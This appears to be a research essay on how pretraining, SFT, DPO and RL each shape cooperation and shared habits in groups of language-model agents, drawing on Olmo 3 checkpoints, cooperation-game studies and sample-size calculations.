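On a strict test of instruction following, RL raised Olmo 3's 7B Think model from 28.3 to 41.6 but its 7B Instruct model only from 29.3 to 32.3. Both models had similar scores before RL, so a ceiling on the test can't explain the difference in gains. They differed in their earlier training and in some details of the RL, since Instruct had easier mathematics and coding prompts and a shorter limit on its answers. When Ettinger and colleagues ran RL on the 7B Think model from its SFT checkpoint and from its DPO checkpoint, the DPO checkpoint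 was the better start overall, but the SFT checkpoint gave higher scores on some tests.

A training stage can also have effects that appear only after a later stage. Ettinger and colleagues found that the DPO model tuned with the length filter on Instruct's preference data, described earlier, wrote shorter answers and scored lower on benchmarks than one tuned without it. After RL, however, the 7B model that had started from the filtered checkpoint was stronger. A comparison that stopped at DPO would have shown only the lower scores. Similarly, preference tuning could give agents a leaning that has no visible effect on their stories until RL amplifies it, and the stage effect measured for RL would then include the whole change.

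Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch, which skips SFT and DPO, helps here. Together with the main 7B Think lineage, it gives four checkpoints:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without SFT and DPO | Base | RL-Zero |
| With SFT and DPO | Think DPO | Think RL |

If groups on RL-Zero invent myths far more often than groups on the base model, RL can produce the habit on its own. If only the bottom row shows a rise, RL depends on something the earlier stages supplied. Continuing the invented example, suppose RL-Zero groups kept a myth going in 35% of runs. RL would then add 25 points starting from the base model and remove 5 starting from the DPO model, so its effect would depend on the starting model. The two RL runs used different prompt sets, so a modest gap between the rows shouldn't carry much weight.

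Comparing checkpoints isolates a training stage only if the earlier checkpoint is the later one's parent, which is easy to get wrong. Liu and colleagues note that the listed parent of the SFT release of SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, can read longer documents than the ordinary published base model they tested. For InternLM2, they had to choose between two pretrained releases because one had received extra pretraining that the SFT model never had. They also compare Olmo 3's base model with Instruct SFT, a comparison that covers training on two SFT datasets at once.

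### Base models have no chat format

A finished assistant is trained on conversations with a system prompt and special markers between turns, which rarely or never appear in a base model's training data. Giving both models the same chat prompt therefore puts the base model at a disadvantage, but if the base model gets a plain transcript instead, the prompts differ as well as the training.

When Ettinger and colleagues prepared RL-Zero, they found that simple prompts greatly outperformed the templates used for post-trained models, because the midtraining data had excluded most special formatting. They therefore wrote a plain prompt for each subject. A society running on RL-Zero should probably use plain prompts too, although the Think model it is compared with learned a different style.

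One way to separate the effect of training from the effect of the chat format is to run each post-trained checkpoint twice, once with its own chat format and once with the plain transcript that the base model gets. The plain run gives a matched comparison with the base model. The difference between the two runs of a single checkpoint shows how much the format alone matters, and a stage effect no bigger than that difference is weak evidence. It also helps to record how often each checkpoint makes a valid tool call, because a base agent that can't use the text store will leave fewer stories there, whatever its inclinations.

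Base models can also produce behaviour that only looks like culture. Liu and colleagues asked every checkpoint to write a reason and then pick one of the permitted actions, which keeps badly formed answers out of the results. SmolLM2's base model contributed to the common pool in at least 99.8% of decisions at every payoff they tried. This could be steadfast cooperation, but the model could also have been repeating the word "contribute" after seeing forty rounds of it above the question.

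Other evidence makes it plausible that base agents are only copying. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed base models a few worked questions that all had the same answer, followed by one with a different answer. On a letter-counting version, Olmo 3 7B repeated the earlier answer almost every time, throughout pretraining. In a society, an agent like that would preserve any phrase it found in the store, and an analyst counting long-lived vocabulary would record a tradition. One way to check is to plant a meaningless phrase in the store at the start of a run. If base agents keep that phrase alive as long as they keep the myth, they are copying.

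### The same training, run again

A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training data, so a second run with a new seed gives a somewhat different model. A released checkpoint comes from a single run, so part of any stage effect measured on it is due to chance.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much models vary between training runs. They took 1B models that others had pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and put each model through the same SFT and DPO twice, with different seeds. They recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models complied with each of about 3,200 prompts written to get around its refusals. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in their post-training seed, their compliance rates across prompts had a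 correlation of 0.984. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. Reusing the pretraining seed raised this only slightly. Two new pretraining runs with the original's seed produced models whose compliance rates correlated with the original's and with each other's at 0.844 on average, because tiny differences in how the chips compute had changed the course of training.

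This is fairly encouraging for comparisons within one lineage. Neighbouring checkpoints come from the same pretraining run, so they share its quirks, and rerunning only the later stages seems to have little effect on which prompts trigger a behaviour. The overall rate of a behaviour is less stable. Of the variation in overall compliance between the 150 models, 19% came from the post-training seed, 32% from the pretraining run and the rest from the data. A single model's compliance typically differed from its dataset's average by about 3.4 points, so a stage effect of three or four points on one pair of released checkpoints could be due to chance. These figures come from small models answering one prompt at a time. Small differences between seeds could grow in a group, where each agent reads what the others wrote.

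Where the budget allows, rerunning a stage with a new seed is the direct test, and retraining with altered data is a stronger test of what caused the change. Using several model families is a less expensive substitute. Liu and colleagues count each of their seven families as a single observation, however many games it played, and their results suggest this is wise. In the common-pool contribution game, differences between families made up about 91% of the variation in the gap between SFT and base models, and differences between payoff settings only 9%. They would therefore have learned little about other families by running more games on the same one.

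### Neighbouring checkpoints can disagree

Chance also matters within a single run. Wen and colleagues tested Olmo 3 and Apertus at many points in pretraining with questions that can lead a model to use a shortcut. In one test, the worked examples are simple sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the final sum breaks the sequence. Olmo 3 32B got 81% of the final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed over the same period.

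The test closest to culture concerned personas. The model read roughly ninety harmless facts about a historical figure, each phrased as a question and answer, and then answered questions as that person. From 2 trillion tokens onward, Olmo 3 32B gave the right name about 90% of the time. When it had to connect the name to other facts, such as who the person's doctor was, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. An agent's ability to stay in character directly affects whether it can keep a myth going.

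Wen and colleagues found that one further training step left the answers unchanged, even with a large step size, so these states are stable for a while. Averaging five checkpoints from the oscillating curve reduced the swings but did not remove them, so the averaged endpoints that Ai2 publishes for its 32B model may have the same problem. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which one prevails.

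Instability during pretraining carries over into later training. Researchers gave the same mathematics training to two Olmo 3 checkpoints, taken after 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8%. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on insecure computer code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, so the effect of the same training stage depended on where in pretraining it began.

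Nobody has shown that free-running agent groups flip like this, and the tests were designed to catch models that are almost evenly split between two answers. But the precaution is easy to take for Olmo 3, because Ai2 has published the intermediate checkpoints. A researcher can run the society on several checkpoints near the end of pretraining and several near the end of SFT, and report the range of results for each stage. If the share of runs showing a habit varies from 5% to 40% across the last few pretraining checkpoints, a figure of 45% after SFT is little evidence that SFT had an effect.

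### How many runs each checkpoint needs

The remaining source of error is the sampling of runs. Two societies on the same checkpoint will go differently, so rates from a handful of runs are rough. Suppose groups on one checkpoint truly show a trait 20% of the time and groups on the next 50% of the time. The usual standard is a test that finds a difference where none exists at most 5% of the time (the significance level) and finds the real one 80% of the time (the power). With true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs needed per checkpoint is approximately

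$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance (two-sided) and 80% power. Here that gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.25)}{0.09} \approx 35.7$$

or 36 runs per checkpoint. A common variant of the formula gives 39. The number climbs quickly as the gap narrows:

| True rates | Runs per checkpoint |
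|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 20 |
| 20% and 50% | 36 |
| 20% and 40% | 79 |
| 20% and 30% | 291 |

Because the five agents in a run read one another's messages for a hundred cycles, the whole run counts as one observation, even if they write thousands of messages. Jones and Hauert had five runs of each of their two line-ups. With five runs per checkpoint, an exact test would detect a change from 20% to 50% in the share of runs with a given outcome only about 7% of the time. Liu and colleagues also used five runs for each payoff setting, but they measured average cooperation over 200 rounds, which is more precise than a yes or no per run, and they pooled many settings.

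Four checkpoints at 36 runs each take 144 runs. Testing all three steps between successive checkpoints makes a false alarm more likely. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% significance threshold by three, raises the requirement to 48 runs per checkpoint, or 192 in total. In an environment the size of the Bristol one, with three agents and a hundred cycles, this is about 58,000 agent turns, which is manageable on a 7B model.

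Estimating the part of a stage effect due to interaction between agents takes more runs than estimating the whole effect, because it combines four uncertain rates instead of two. In the DPO row of the invented table, detecting the 30-point stage effect takes 40 runs per checkpoint, while detecting the 25 points due to interaction takes about 107 group runs and 107 solo baselines per checkpoint. A study with 36 runs per checkpoint can therefore find a large jump at a stage without being able to show whether interaction between the agents contributed to it.

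## Cooperation games played at each training stage

Economic games are among the simplest settings for comparing groups across checkpoints. *CoopShift* (Liu et al., October 2026) made this comparison for seven lineages. Agents in these games can only pick from a fixed set of actions. They have no text store and cannot start a myth. But their choices are easy to count, so the researchers could compare training stages without first deciding what qualifies as a tradition.

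The study used three checkpoints from each lineage: the base model, the SFT model and a later model trained with preference tuning or RL. The third checkpoint's label, "Aligned", means only that it has had this later training. Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Zephyr 7B, which Hugging Face built on Mistral 7B, were trained with DPO. InternLM2 7B and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 8B were trained using RL with a reward learned from human preferences, and DeepSeekMath 7B, a mathematics model, was trained with another form of RL.

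| Game | Cooperative choice | Temptation | Payoff settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Put a unit into a shared pool | Keep it and share the pool anyway | 8 |
| Common-pool resource | Take a little | Take more, which lowers everyone's yield | 16 |
| Donation | Pay a cost so that the others gain | Pay nothing and collect | 12 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Bear the cost of something everyone gets | Leave it to someone else | 12 |
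| Assurance | Join a project that pays only if enough players join | Take a smaller, certain payment | 8 |
| Trust | Invest, or return part of an investment | Keep the money | 12 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Claim a high amount | Undercut the other player slightly | 16 |

Players in the traveler's dilemma can choose from many claims, so Liu and colleagues report the average claim on a scale from 0 to 100. Their overall cooperation rates cover the other six games, which have two choices each.

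In the repeated version, two to five copies of one checkpoint play together for 200 rounds. The prompt puts the chance of another round at 99% after each one and tells the agent to earn as much as it can in the long run, but doesn't mention that play stops at round 200. Agents see the previous two rounds in half of the games and the previous forty in the other half. There are 17,640 games, covering 84 payoff settings, 21 checkpoints and two history lengths, with five runs of each combination. Each checkpoint also plays every payoff setting 20 times as a single decision, with no past or future rounds.

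### The payoffs of the public-goods game

Each of $n$ players receives one unit per round and either keeps it or puts it into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by $r$ and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. If $a_i$ is 1 when player $i$ contributes and 0 otherwise, and $k$ players contribute in total, player $i$ earns

$$u_i = 1 - a_i + \alpha k, \qquad \alpha = \frac{r}{n}$$

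Here $\alpha$ is what each player gets back from every unit in the pool. With three players and $\alpha = 0.6$, one player's earnings are:

| Own choice | Neither of the others contributes | One does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Keep | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Keeping the unit earns a player 0.4 more in every column. If all three players keep their units, each earns 1.0 instead of the 1.8 they could have had.

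Repeated play can make contributing worthwhile even for a selfish player. Suppose the other two players contribute until someone stops and then never contribute again. A player who keeps the unit gains 0.4 once and loses 0.8 in every later round, and with a 99% chance of continuing, the expected number of later rounds is 99. Contributing is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least one third. In the harshest setting that Liu and colleagues tested (three players, $\alpha = 0.4$), that chance must be at least three quarters. A selfish player could therefore sensibly contribute in all eight settings, but never contributing is just as sensible if nobody else does. Which outcome a group reaches depends on how its members react to the record of past rounds.

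### Cooperation falls when agents see further back

Showing players a longer record of past rounds often reduces cooperation, even though it gives them more evidence about one another. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much the same team, had seven finished models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. Seeing a few past rounds raised cooperation in most models, which rarely cooperated in the public-goods and trust games when they saw none. With more than a few rounds visible, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a decline the paper calls the memory curse. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92% of its prisoner's dilemma choices with two rounds visible and in 21% with eighty.

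The contents of the record seem to cause the drop in cooperation. In a follow-up test on the trust game, Liu, Li and colleagues kept eighty rounds in the prompt but replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. A plausible explanation is that one refusal to cooperate stays in the prompt for many rounds, and each agent that retaliates adds another refusal for the others to read.

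CoopShift extends this work by locating the training stage at which the curse sets in. For a checkpoint $s$, let $p_s(L)$ be its cooperation rate with $L$ past rounds visible. The effect of the longer history is

$$H_s = p_s(40) - p_s(2)$$

and a negative value means that the checkpoint suffers from the curse. Averaged over the seven lineages, in percentage points:

| Checkpoint | Mean $H_s$ | Standard deviation across lineages | Lineages in which cooperation fell |
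|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 | 3.9 | 2 of 7 |
| SFT | −8.1 | 5.5 | 7 of 7 |
| Aligned | −10.9 | 6.4 | 7 of 7 |

The aligned checkpoints lose 9.8 points more than the base models, and 6.9 of those points, about 70%, are present after SFT. The later stage adds the other 2.8, with a 95% interval from about −6.9 to +1.2, so it may add nothing. The interval for the SFT step runs from −13.7 to −0.2 and only just excludes zero. The lineage counts also give moderate evidence, since the decline grew at SFT in six of the seven. If growth and shrinkage were equally likely, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about one time in eight.

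### How the lineages differ

The average hides several different histories. The table gives the change in cooperation when agents see forty rounds instead of two.

| Lineage | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
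| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| InternLM2 7B | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |

The curse already appears in two base models: InternLM2's and the Qwen3 8B model from which Nvidia built Nemotron-Cascade. InternLM2 is the only lineage in which post-training made the decline smaller. Pretraining can therefore produce the curse on its own, although in most of these lineages it didn't.

Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are the most useful models for tracing a habit to its source in training, because Ai2 publishes the data for both models' later stages. SFT reduced cooperation in both models, but preference tuning (DPO) had opposite effects. It roughly doubled the loss of cooperation in Tülu 3 and reversed about a third of the loss in Olmo 3. Ai2 ran both recipes, so preference tuning can evidently push group behaviour in either direction even within one lab. The 15-point drop at Olmo 3's SFT stage combines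 the effects of the Instruct model's two SFT datasets. Running the games on the Think SFT checkpoint would show which dataset contributed more.

The two lineages also started with very different cooperation rates. With forty rounds visible, the Llama 3.1 base model behind Tülu 3 contributed to the pool about 98% of the time, whatever the return. Depending on the return, the rate was between 26% and 51% after SFT and between 18% and 45% after DPO. Olmo 3's base model contributed only 3% to 20% of the time, so SFT could reduce its cooperation only slightly in that game. Its cooperation fell more in the common-pool game, where agents held back in about 48% of choices at the base stage, 12% after SFT and 9% after DPO.

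The last training stage could greatly increase or decrease cooperation. Zephyr's contributions to the public pool rose by about 35 points at DPO, to roughly 89%, while DeepSeekMath's fell by about 32 points at RL, to under 4%. The average effect of the last stage in that game, across all seven lineages, was less than one point, which understates how much the stage changed some of them.

Evidence from finished models points the same way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that which company made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. The paper attributes this to the training pipeline. But a company's models share much more than their post-training, so the comparison can't show which training stage caused the difference.

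Liu, Li and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on suitable data can weaken the curse. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on public-goods reasoning that looked ahead to later rounds. With eighty rounds visible, this raised its contribution rate from 50% to nearly 100%, and the model also cooperated more in three games outside the new data. They selected the examples by reasoning style, not by action, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Either way, SFT does not have to make agents worse at handling a long record, although the datasets behind most of these seven lineages seem to have done so.

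### Whether the base models were playing

With forty rounds visible, the base models look far more cooperative than their successors in every two-choice game. The table shows results for five of these games and the traveler's dilemma, averaged over lineages and payoffs.

| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common-pool resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
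| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |
| Traveler's dilemma (average claim, 0 to 100) | 40 | 67 | 62 |

In the three-player public-goods example above, the base models contribute 59% on average at that return and the SFT models 39%, which would earn each player about 1.47 and 1.31 units a round, respectively. On these figures, SFT makes groups poorer. The traveler's dilemma gives the opposite result, with the base models making the lowest claims, but the reason may have little to do with cooperation.

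The base models also had to give a rationale and then pick a label. SmolLM2's base model, whose near-constant contributions to the pool may have been mere repetition, also cooperated in more than 99% of its choices in the other four symmetric two-choice games and claimed about 4 out of 100 in the traveler's dilemma. A model that always wrote the first label listed could produce this pattern if the labels were ordered as in the prompts for *The Memory Curse*, where A0 was always the cooperative action in the two-choice games and the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. Liu and colleagues built on that framework and do not report shuffling the labels. This explanation for the pattern is a guess, but a rerun with the labels in random order would settle it.

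The models' responses to payoffs give a further reason for doubt. A model that understands the game should cooperate less when cooperation requires a larger sacrifice. Liu and colleagues fitted a line to each model's cooperation rate across the payoff range. For five of the seven base models, the fitted change was never much more than four points in the five symmetric games. SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 cooperated nearly all the time in most games. InternLM2 and Mistral stayed near 40% or 50% in most of them, about the rate expected from random choice. Only the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models clearly responded to the payoffs. Olmo 3's agents volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering required a small sacrifice and 30% when it required a large one.

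An agent that doesn't respond to the game won't respond to its history either, so part of the apparent new curse at SFT may come from the model starting to respond to the game. The figures fit this reading fairly well. SFT added about 10 points to the decline in the three lineages whose base models nearly always cooperated, and about 4.6 on average in the other four. The curse still deepened at SFT in the two lineages whose base models plainly did respond to payoffs, by 15 points in Olmo 3 and 5 in Nemotron-Cascade, though this is only two lineages.

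Requiring a rationale may also have contributed to the change at SFT. In the earlier work, a long record generally reduced cooperation less in finished models that gave only a decision than in those that first reasoned in writing. With eighty rounds visible in the trust game, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time when it answered directly and 7% of the time when it had to reason. SFT teaches a model to write reasons that lead to its answers, so CoopShift's agents might have changed less at that stage if they had only named an action.

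### Single decisions and shared pasts

In the volunteer's dilemma discussed earlier, the same training can appear to have one effect in a single decision and the opposite effect over 200 rounds of play. The public-goods and common-pool games show the same pattern on average.

| Game | Aligned minus SFT, single decision | Aligned minus SFT, repeated play | Lineages in which the gap shrank or reversed |
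|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 | 5 of 7 |
| Common-pool resource | +3.5 | −7.1 | 5 of 7 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 | 4 of 7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 | 7 of 7 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 | 3 of 7 |
| Trust | −3.9 | +0.2 | 2 of 7 |

The last column counts the lineages in which the aligned model did worse relative to SFT in repeated play than in one-shot play. Only the volunteer's dilemma gives a clear result, with a shift of 9.9 points and a standard deviation of 5.2 across lineages. The public-goods shift is 9.4 points, but its standard deviation is 20. The aligned model's one-shot advantage can disappear when agents interact, but these data don't show that it usually does.

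Liu and colleagues also ran two tests in which the checkpoints read the same records. In the first, they wrote records showing seven patterns of behaviour, such as everyone cooperating or nobody cooperating, and asked each checkpoint for one decision in round 41. Half of the prompts stated that this was the final round. The other half stated that another round would follow with 99% probability, that others would see the choice, and that the aim was long-run earnings.

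The effect of these instructions depended on the game. In the common-pool game, the promise of a future increased how often agents held back by 6 points in the base models, 14 after SFT and 25 in the aligned models. This is consistent with post-training making agents follow the wording of a prompt more closely, although the aligned models' response varied widely between lineages. In the public-goods game, the same promise made almost no difference in the base models, raised contributions by 2.5 points after SFT and lowered them by 3.9 in the aligned models. In the traveler's dilemma, it made agents claim less at every stage.

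In the second test, Liu and colleagues took real records from SFT and aligned groups playing the public-goods game and showed them to some agents but not others. When the prompt stated that more rounds would follow, seeing the record lowered contributions by 16 points in SFT models and 22 in aligned ones. When the prompt described the round as the last, the reductions were 16 and 12 points, respectively.

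The final-round result is more revealing because keeping the unit earns more in that round whatever anyone did before, so a player who cares only about earnings has no use for the record. The agents reacted to it anyway, which looks more like resentment or imitation than planning. Hiding the records also shortened the prompt, but the earlier test with invented rounds suggests that length alone has little effect. The difference between the stages is less certain because the interval for how much the aligned models' extra reaction depends on the prospect of future rounds includes zero, and the base models did not take this test.

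### What later reinforcement learning does

Liu and colleagues used the DPO checkpoints for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, but both lineages continue with a stage of RL, so the finished models may behave differently. Nemotron-Cascade gives some idea of how much, because Nvidia released a checkpoint after each of several rounds of RL. Liu and colleagues ran all seven checkpoints on a slightly different set of 82 payoff settings.

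| Checkpoint | Rewards used at this stage | Cooperation, 2 rounds visible | Cooperation, 40 rounds visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen3 8B) | None | 60.9% | 54.5% | −6.4 |
| SFT | None | 56.4% | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| Human-preference RL | A learned model of human preferences | 58.6% | 38.7% | −19.9 |
| Instruction-following RL | Obeying explicit constraints | 67.6% | 55.9% | −11.7 |
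| Mathematics RL | Correct answers | 69.1% | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| Code RL | Passing tests | 63.1% | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| Software-engineering RL | Matching reference repairs | 64.7% | 54.3% | −10.4 |

The human-preference checkpoint, which represents "Aligned" in the main comparison, cooperates the least of any checkpoint on the training path. The next stage raised cooperation by 17 points with forty rounds of history visible. The last checkpoint cooperates about as often as the base model when the history is long, but its cooperation falls more than the base model's as the history grows from two rounds to forty.

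Choosing the last checkpoint as Nemotron's aligned model would have changed the main result a little. Nemotron's loss between SFT and Aligned would have been about zero instead of 8.8 points, and the average over the seven lineages would have been roughly 1.5 points instead of 2.8. The larger loss between base and SFT would have stayed the same.

It is unclear why instruction-following RL increased cooperation. That stage also made agents less sensitive to payoffs. Averaged over the five symmetric games, with forty rounds visible, the fitted drop in cooperation across the payoff range shrank from 12.6 points to 0.8, then returned to 12.8 by the end of training. After instruction-following RL, agents may have been following the prompt's request for long-run earnings without working out what it implied.

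Work on reasoning models suggests that Olmo 3's RL stage, which consists mostly of mathematics, code and precise instructions, would lower cooperation, whereas it would raise cooperation if Olmo 3 behaved like Nemotron-Cascade. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven model families in public-goods games where players could pay to punish free-riders, and found that models with more reasoning ability cooperated less. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models refuse to cooperate in single-decision dilemmas, usually in every trial, whether or not they reason first. Both studies used finished models, so they can't separate the effects of RL from those of earlier training stages. The RL checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are public, so running the same games on them would be straightforward.

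### From cooperation rates to culture

A cooperation rate is a poor stand-in for a norm. Two groups can cooperate equally often for quite different reasons. In one, the agents may cooperate whatever happens. In the other, they may cooperate with those who do the same and withdraw from those who don't, which is much closer to what people mean by a norm of fairness. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, separate the two by measuring what an agent does after a betrayal:

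$$\rho = P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{both cooperated}) - P(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{only the partner defected})$$

Both terms refer to the previous round. A value near zero means the agent ignores betrayal, and a high value means it cooperates less afterwards. SmolLM2's base model, with a rate over 99%, would score close to zero.

Jung and colleagues had finished models play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programs with fixed strategies. Instruction-tuned models were often reluctant to retaliate, while reasoning models tended to favour the immediate payoff. A short reminder to maximise earnings over all the rounds made several of the reasoning models more reciprocal. The reluctance to retaliate seems to conflict with CoopShift, where post-trained agents cooperated less once they could see more of the past. However, the two studies used different models, opponents and lengths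 of play, and a group of copies can end up in mutual refusal even if each agent retaliates only occasionally. Computing $\rho$ from Liu and colleagues' existing games would show whether SFT teaches agents to reciprocate or merely to cooperate less.

A higher rate is also not always better for the group. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough, and any others incur the cost without adding any benefit. Suppose three players volunteer independently at the average rates from the highest-cost setting, where volunteering costs 87.5% of the benefit $B$ that each player receives. Base agents, volunteering 70% of the time, would almost always secure the benefit and earn about $0.36B$ each. Aligned agents, volunteering 34% of the time, would miss it in 29% of rounds but still earn about $0.41B$ each. Real players react to one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a lower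 rate in this game could reflect a better division of labour.

These experiments show some features of culture, such as a habit spreading through behaviour alone. Liu, Li and colleagues mixed long-memory agents, which saw eighty rounds, with short-memory agents, which saw two. A single long-memory agent lowered the whole group's earnings in the public-goods game. The short-memory agents partly resisted this effect. In one model, a lone short-memory agent cooperated 33 points more often than its two long-memory partners.

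Groups of identical agents can also settle on different habits. In the assurance game, where either joining or staying out is stable once everyone does it, the Qwen3 base model joined nearly 100% of the time in every run. After SFT, at the lowest reward for joining, Nemotron-Cascade joined 59% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 35 points across five runs. Some groups evidently settled into joining and others into staying out, although they had the same weights, prompt and payoffs. Conventions ordinarily work this way, and here they first became possible at SFT. But a convention is cultural content only if members pass it on, and the players in these games never change. Replacing one player halfway through with a copy that has no record of the earlier rounds would show whether a newcomer picks up the group's habit. The released checkpoints make this test possible at every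 stage.

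## Open-ended conversations between copies of OLMo at successive checkpoints

Two copies of a model in open-ended conversation can talk about anything, unlike players in a game, yet many models drift to the same subjects or styles however the conversation starts. Researchers call such an end point an attractor state, a term from the mathematics of systems that settle down over time. In February 2026 a researcher in the MATS programme, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, looked for attractor states in a range of finished models and then repeated the experiment on Olmo checkpoints. Each conversation has only two agents, but they can invent things.

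### Thirty turns with nothing to do

Both copies got the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and talked for 30 turns. The researcher ran one conversation with each of five openers. One was "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" The others promised complete freedom, invited the copies to pursue whatever they wanted, proposed an open conversation, or told them to go wherever felt right.

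Several commercial models behaved much the same way whichever of the five openers was used. Copies of GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and procedures and then kept revising them. When the researcher asked them to talk about climbing instead, they eventually repeated the same line about gym grades to each other.

For Olmo 3 32B Think, the researcher ran checkpoints from within SFT, from the end of DPO and from several points in RL, and stripped out the written reasoning. The conversations changed as follows:

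| Checkpoint | What the two copies did |
|---|---|
| SFT, step 1,000 | Repeated bullet points about safety policy, followed by ever longer chains of postscripts |
| SFT, step 6,000 | Fell into word-for-word loops in all five conversations, trading identical paragraphs of pleasantries |
| DPO | Talked about varied subjects, with no clear attractor |
| RL, steps 50 and 500 | Discussed physics, gene editing and glowing squid, the richest content of the series |
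| RL, step 2,300 | Exchanged short "zen" messages about listening, waiting and being together in four of the five conversations |

The Instruct lineage changed in a similar way between SFT and DPO. After SFT, the copies only repeated empty assistant phrases. After DPO, they produced a programming tutorial, ideas for a festival about artificial general intelligence, and a fantasy story in which glowing grass spreads through a village and brings back memories. In the story, each copy took up the other's characters and advanced the plot. Of the Olmo conversations the researcher quotes, the story comes closest to a shared myth, but it is a single example.

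The researcher concluded that the finished Olmo models have no single clear attractor. Olmo 3.1 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think covered varied topics, though in some conversations the copies ended up saying goodbye endlessly, rewording it each turn. This seems to conflict with the zen exchanges at step 2,300. One possible explanation is that step 2,300 belongs to Olmo 3.1 Think, the version with the longer RL run, so the two findings may concern different models. The difference could also be due to chance.

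### How little five conversations can show

If four out of five conversations turn zen, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is about 28% to 99%. With sixteen out of twenty, the interval would narrow to 56% to 94%. Loops appeared in every conversation at SFT step 6,000, but even that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 48%.

Comparisons between checkpoints are weaker still. If one of the five conversations at an earlier RL checkpoint had also turned zen, an exact test of one in five against four in five would give a p-value of 0.21, so a difference that large would often arise by chance. With none in five at the earlier checkpoint, the p-value would be 0.048, without correcting for the number of checkpoints compared. The five conversations also began with different openers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the opener from ordinary variation between runs.

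The wording of the openers could matter a good deal. One reader objected that all five sound faintly hippie-ish and might steer models towards spiritual talk, and suggested a clinical opener that just announces a test. The climbing conversation suggests that GPT-5.2 keeps its habits when the topic changes, but the researcher did not report testing this for Olmo. Late RL may only have made the model quicker to pick up the mood of the prompt, rather than teaching it the zen style.

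### Compression as a measure of looping

Another reader scored the saved conversations with Brotli, a program that shrinks files. When a passage repeats, the program stores a short pointer to the earlier copy instead of the text, so repetitive conversations shrink the most. The score is

$$R = \frac{\text{size of the original file}}{\text{size of the compressed file}}$$

If thirty messages of 2,000 characters each are all different, and ordinary English compresses about threefold, $R$ is about 3. If all thirty are identical, only the first takes up much space, and $R$ rises above 80.

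The reader's list includes several runs for some of the Olmo 3 32B Think checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Compression ratio of each run |
|---|---|
| SFT, step 1,000 | 17, 24, 43, 54 |
| SFT, step 3,000 | 28, 30 |
| SFT, step 6,000 | 23, 35, 40 |
| SFT, step 9,000 | 35, 36 |
| SFT, step 10,790 | 21, 30 |
| DPO | 16 |
| RL, step 100 | 15 |
| RL, step 400 | 15 |
| RL, step 750 | 17 |
| Finished Olmo 3 Think | 17 |

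The clearest pattern is the drop in compression after SFT. Twelve of the thirteen SFT runs compress more than any run from a later checkpoint. The ratios for OLMo 2 32B also fall, from 20 after SFT to 17 after DPO and 15 for the finished model, though with only one run each.

The scores are much less orderly within SFT. The times in the run names suggest that the researcher went through the whole SFT series twice in succession. Step 1,000 had the highest ratio both times, at 54 and 43, although the researcher picked out step 6,000 as the point where every conversation locked. Two other runs labelled step 1,000, from earlier that day, scored only 17 and 24. Different settings or chance might explain the gap, but the list doesn't include the sampling temperature, message length or prompt for any of the four runs.

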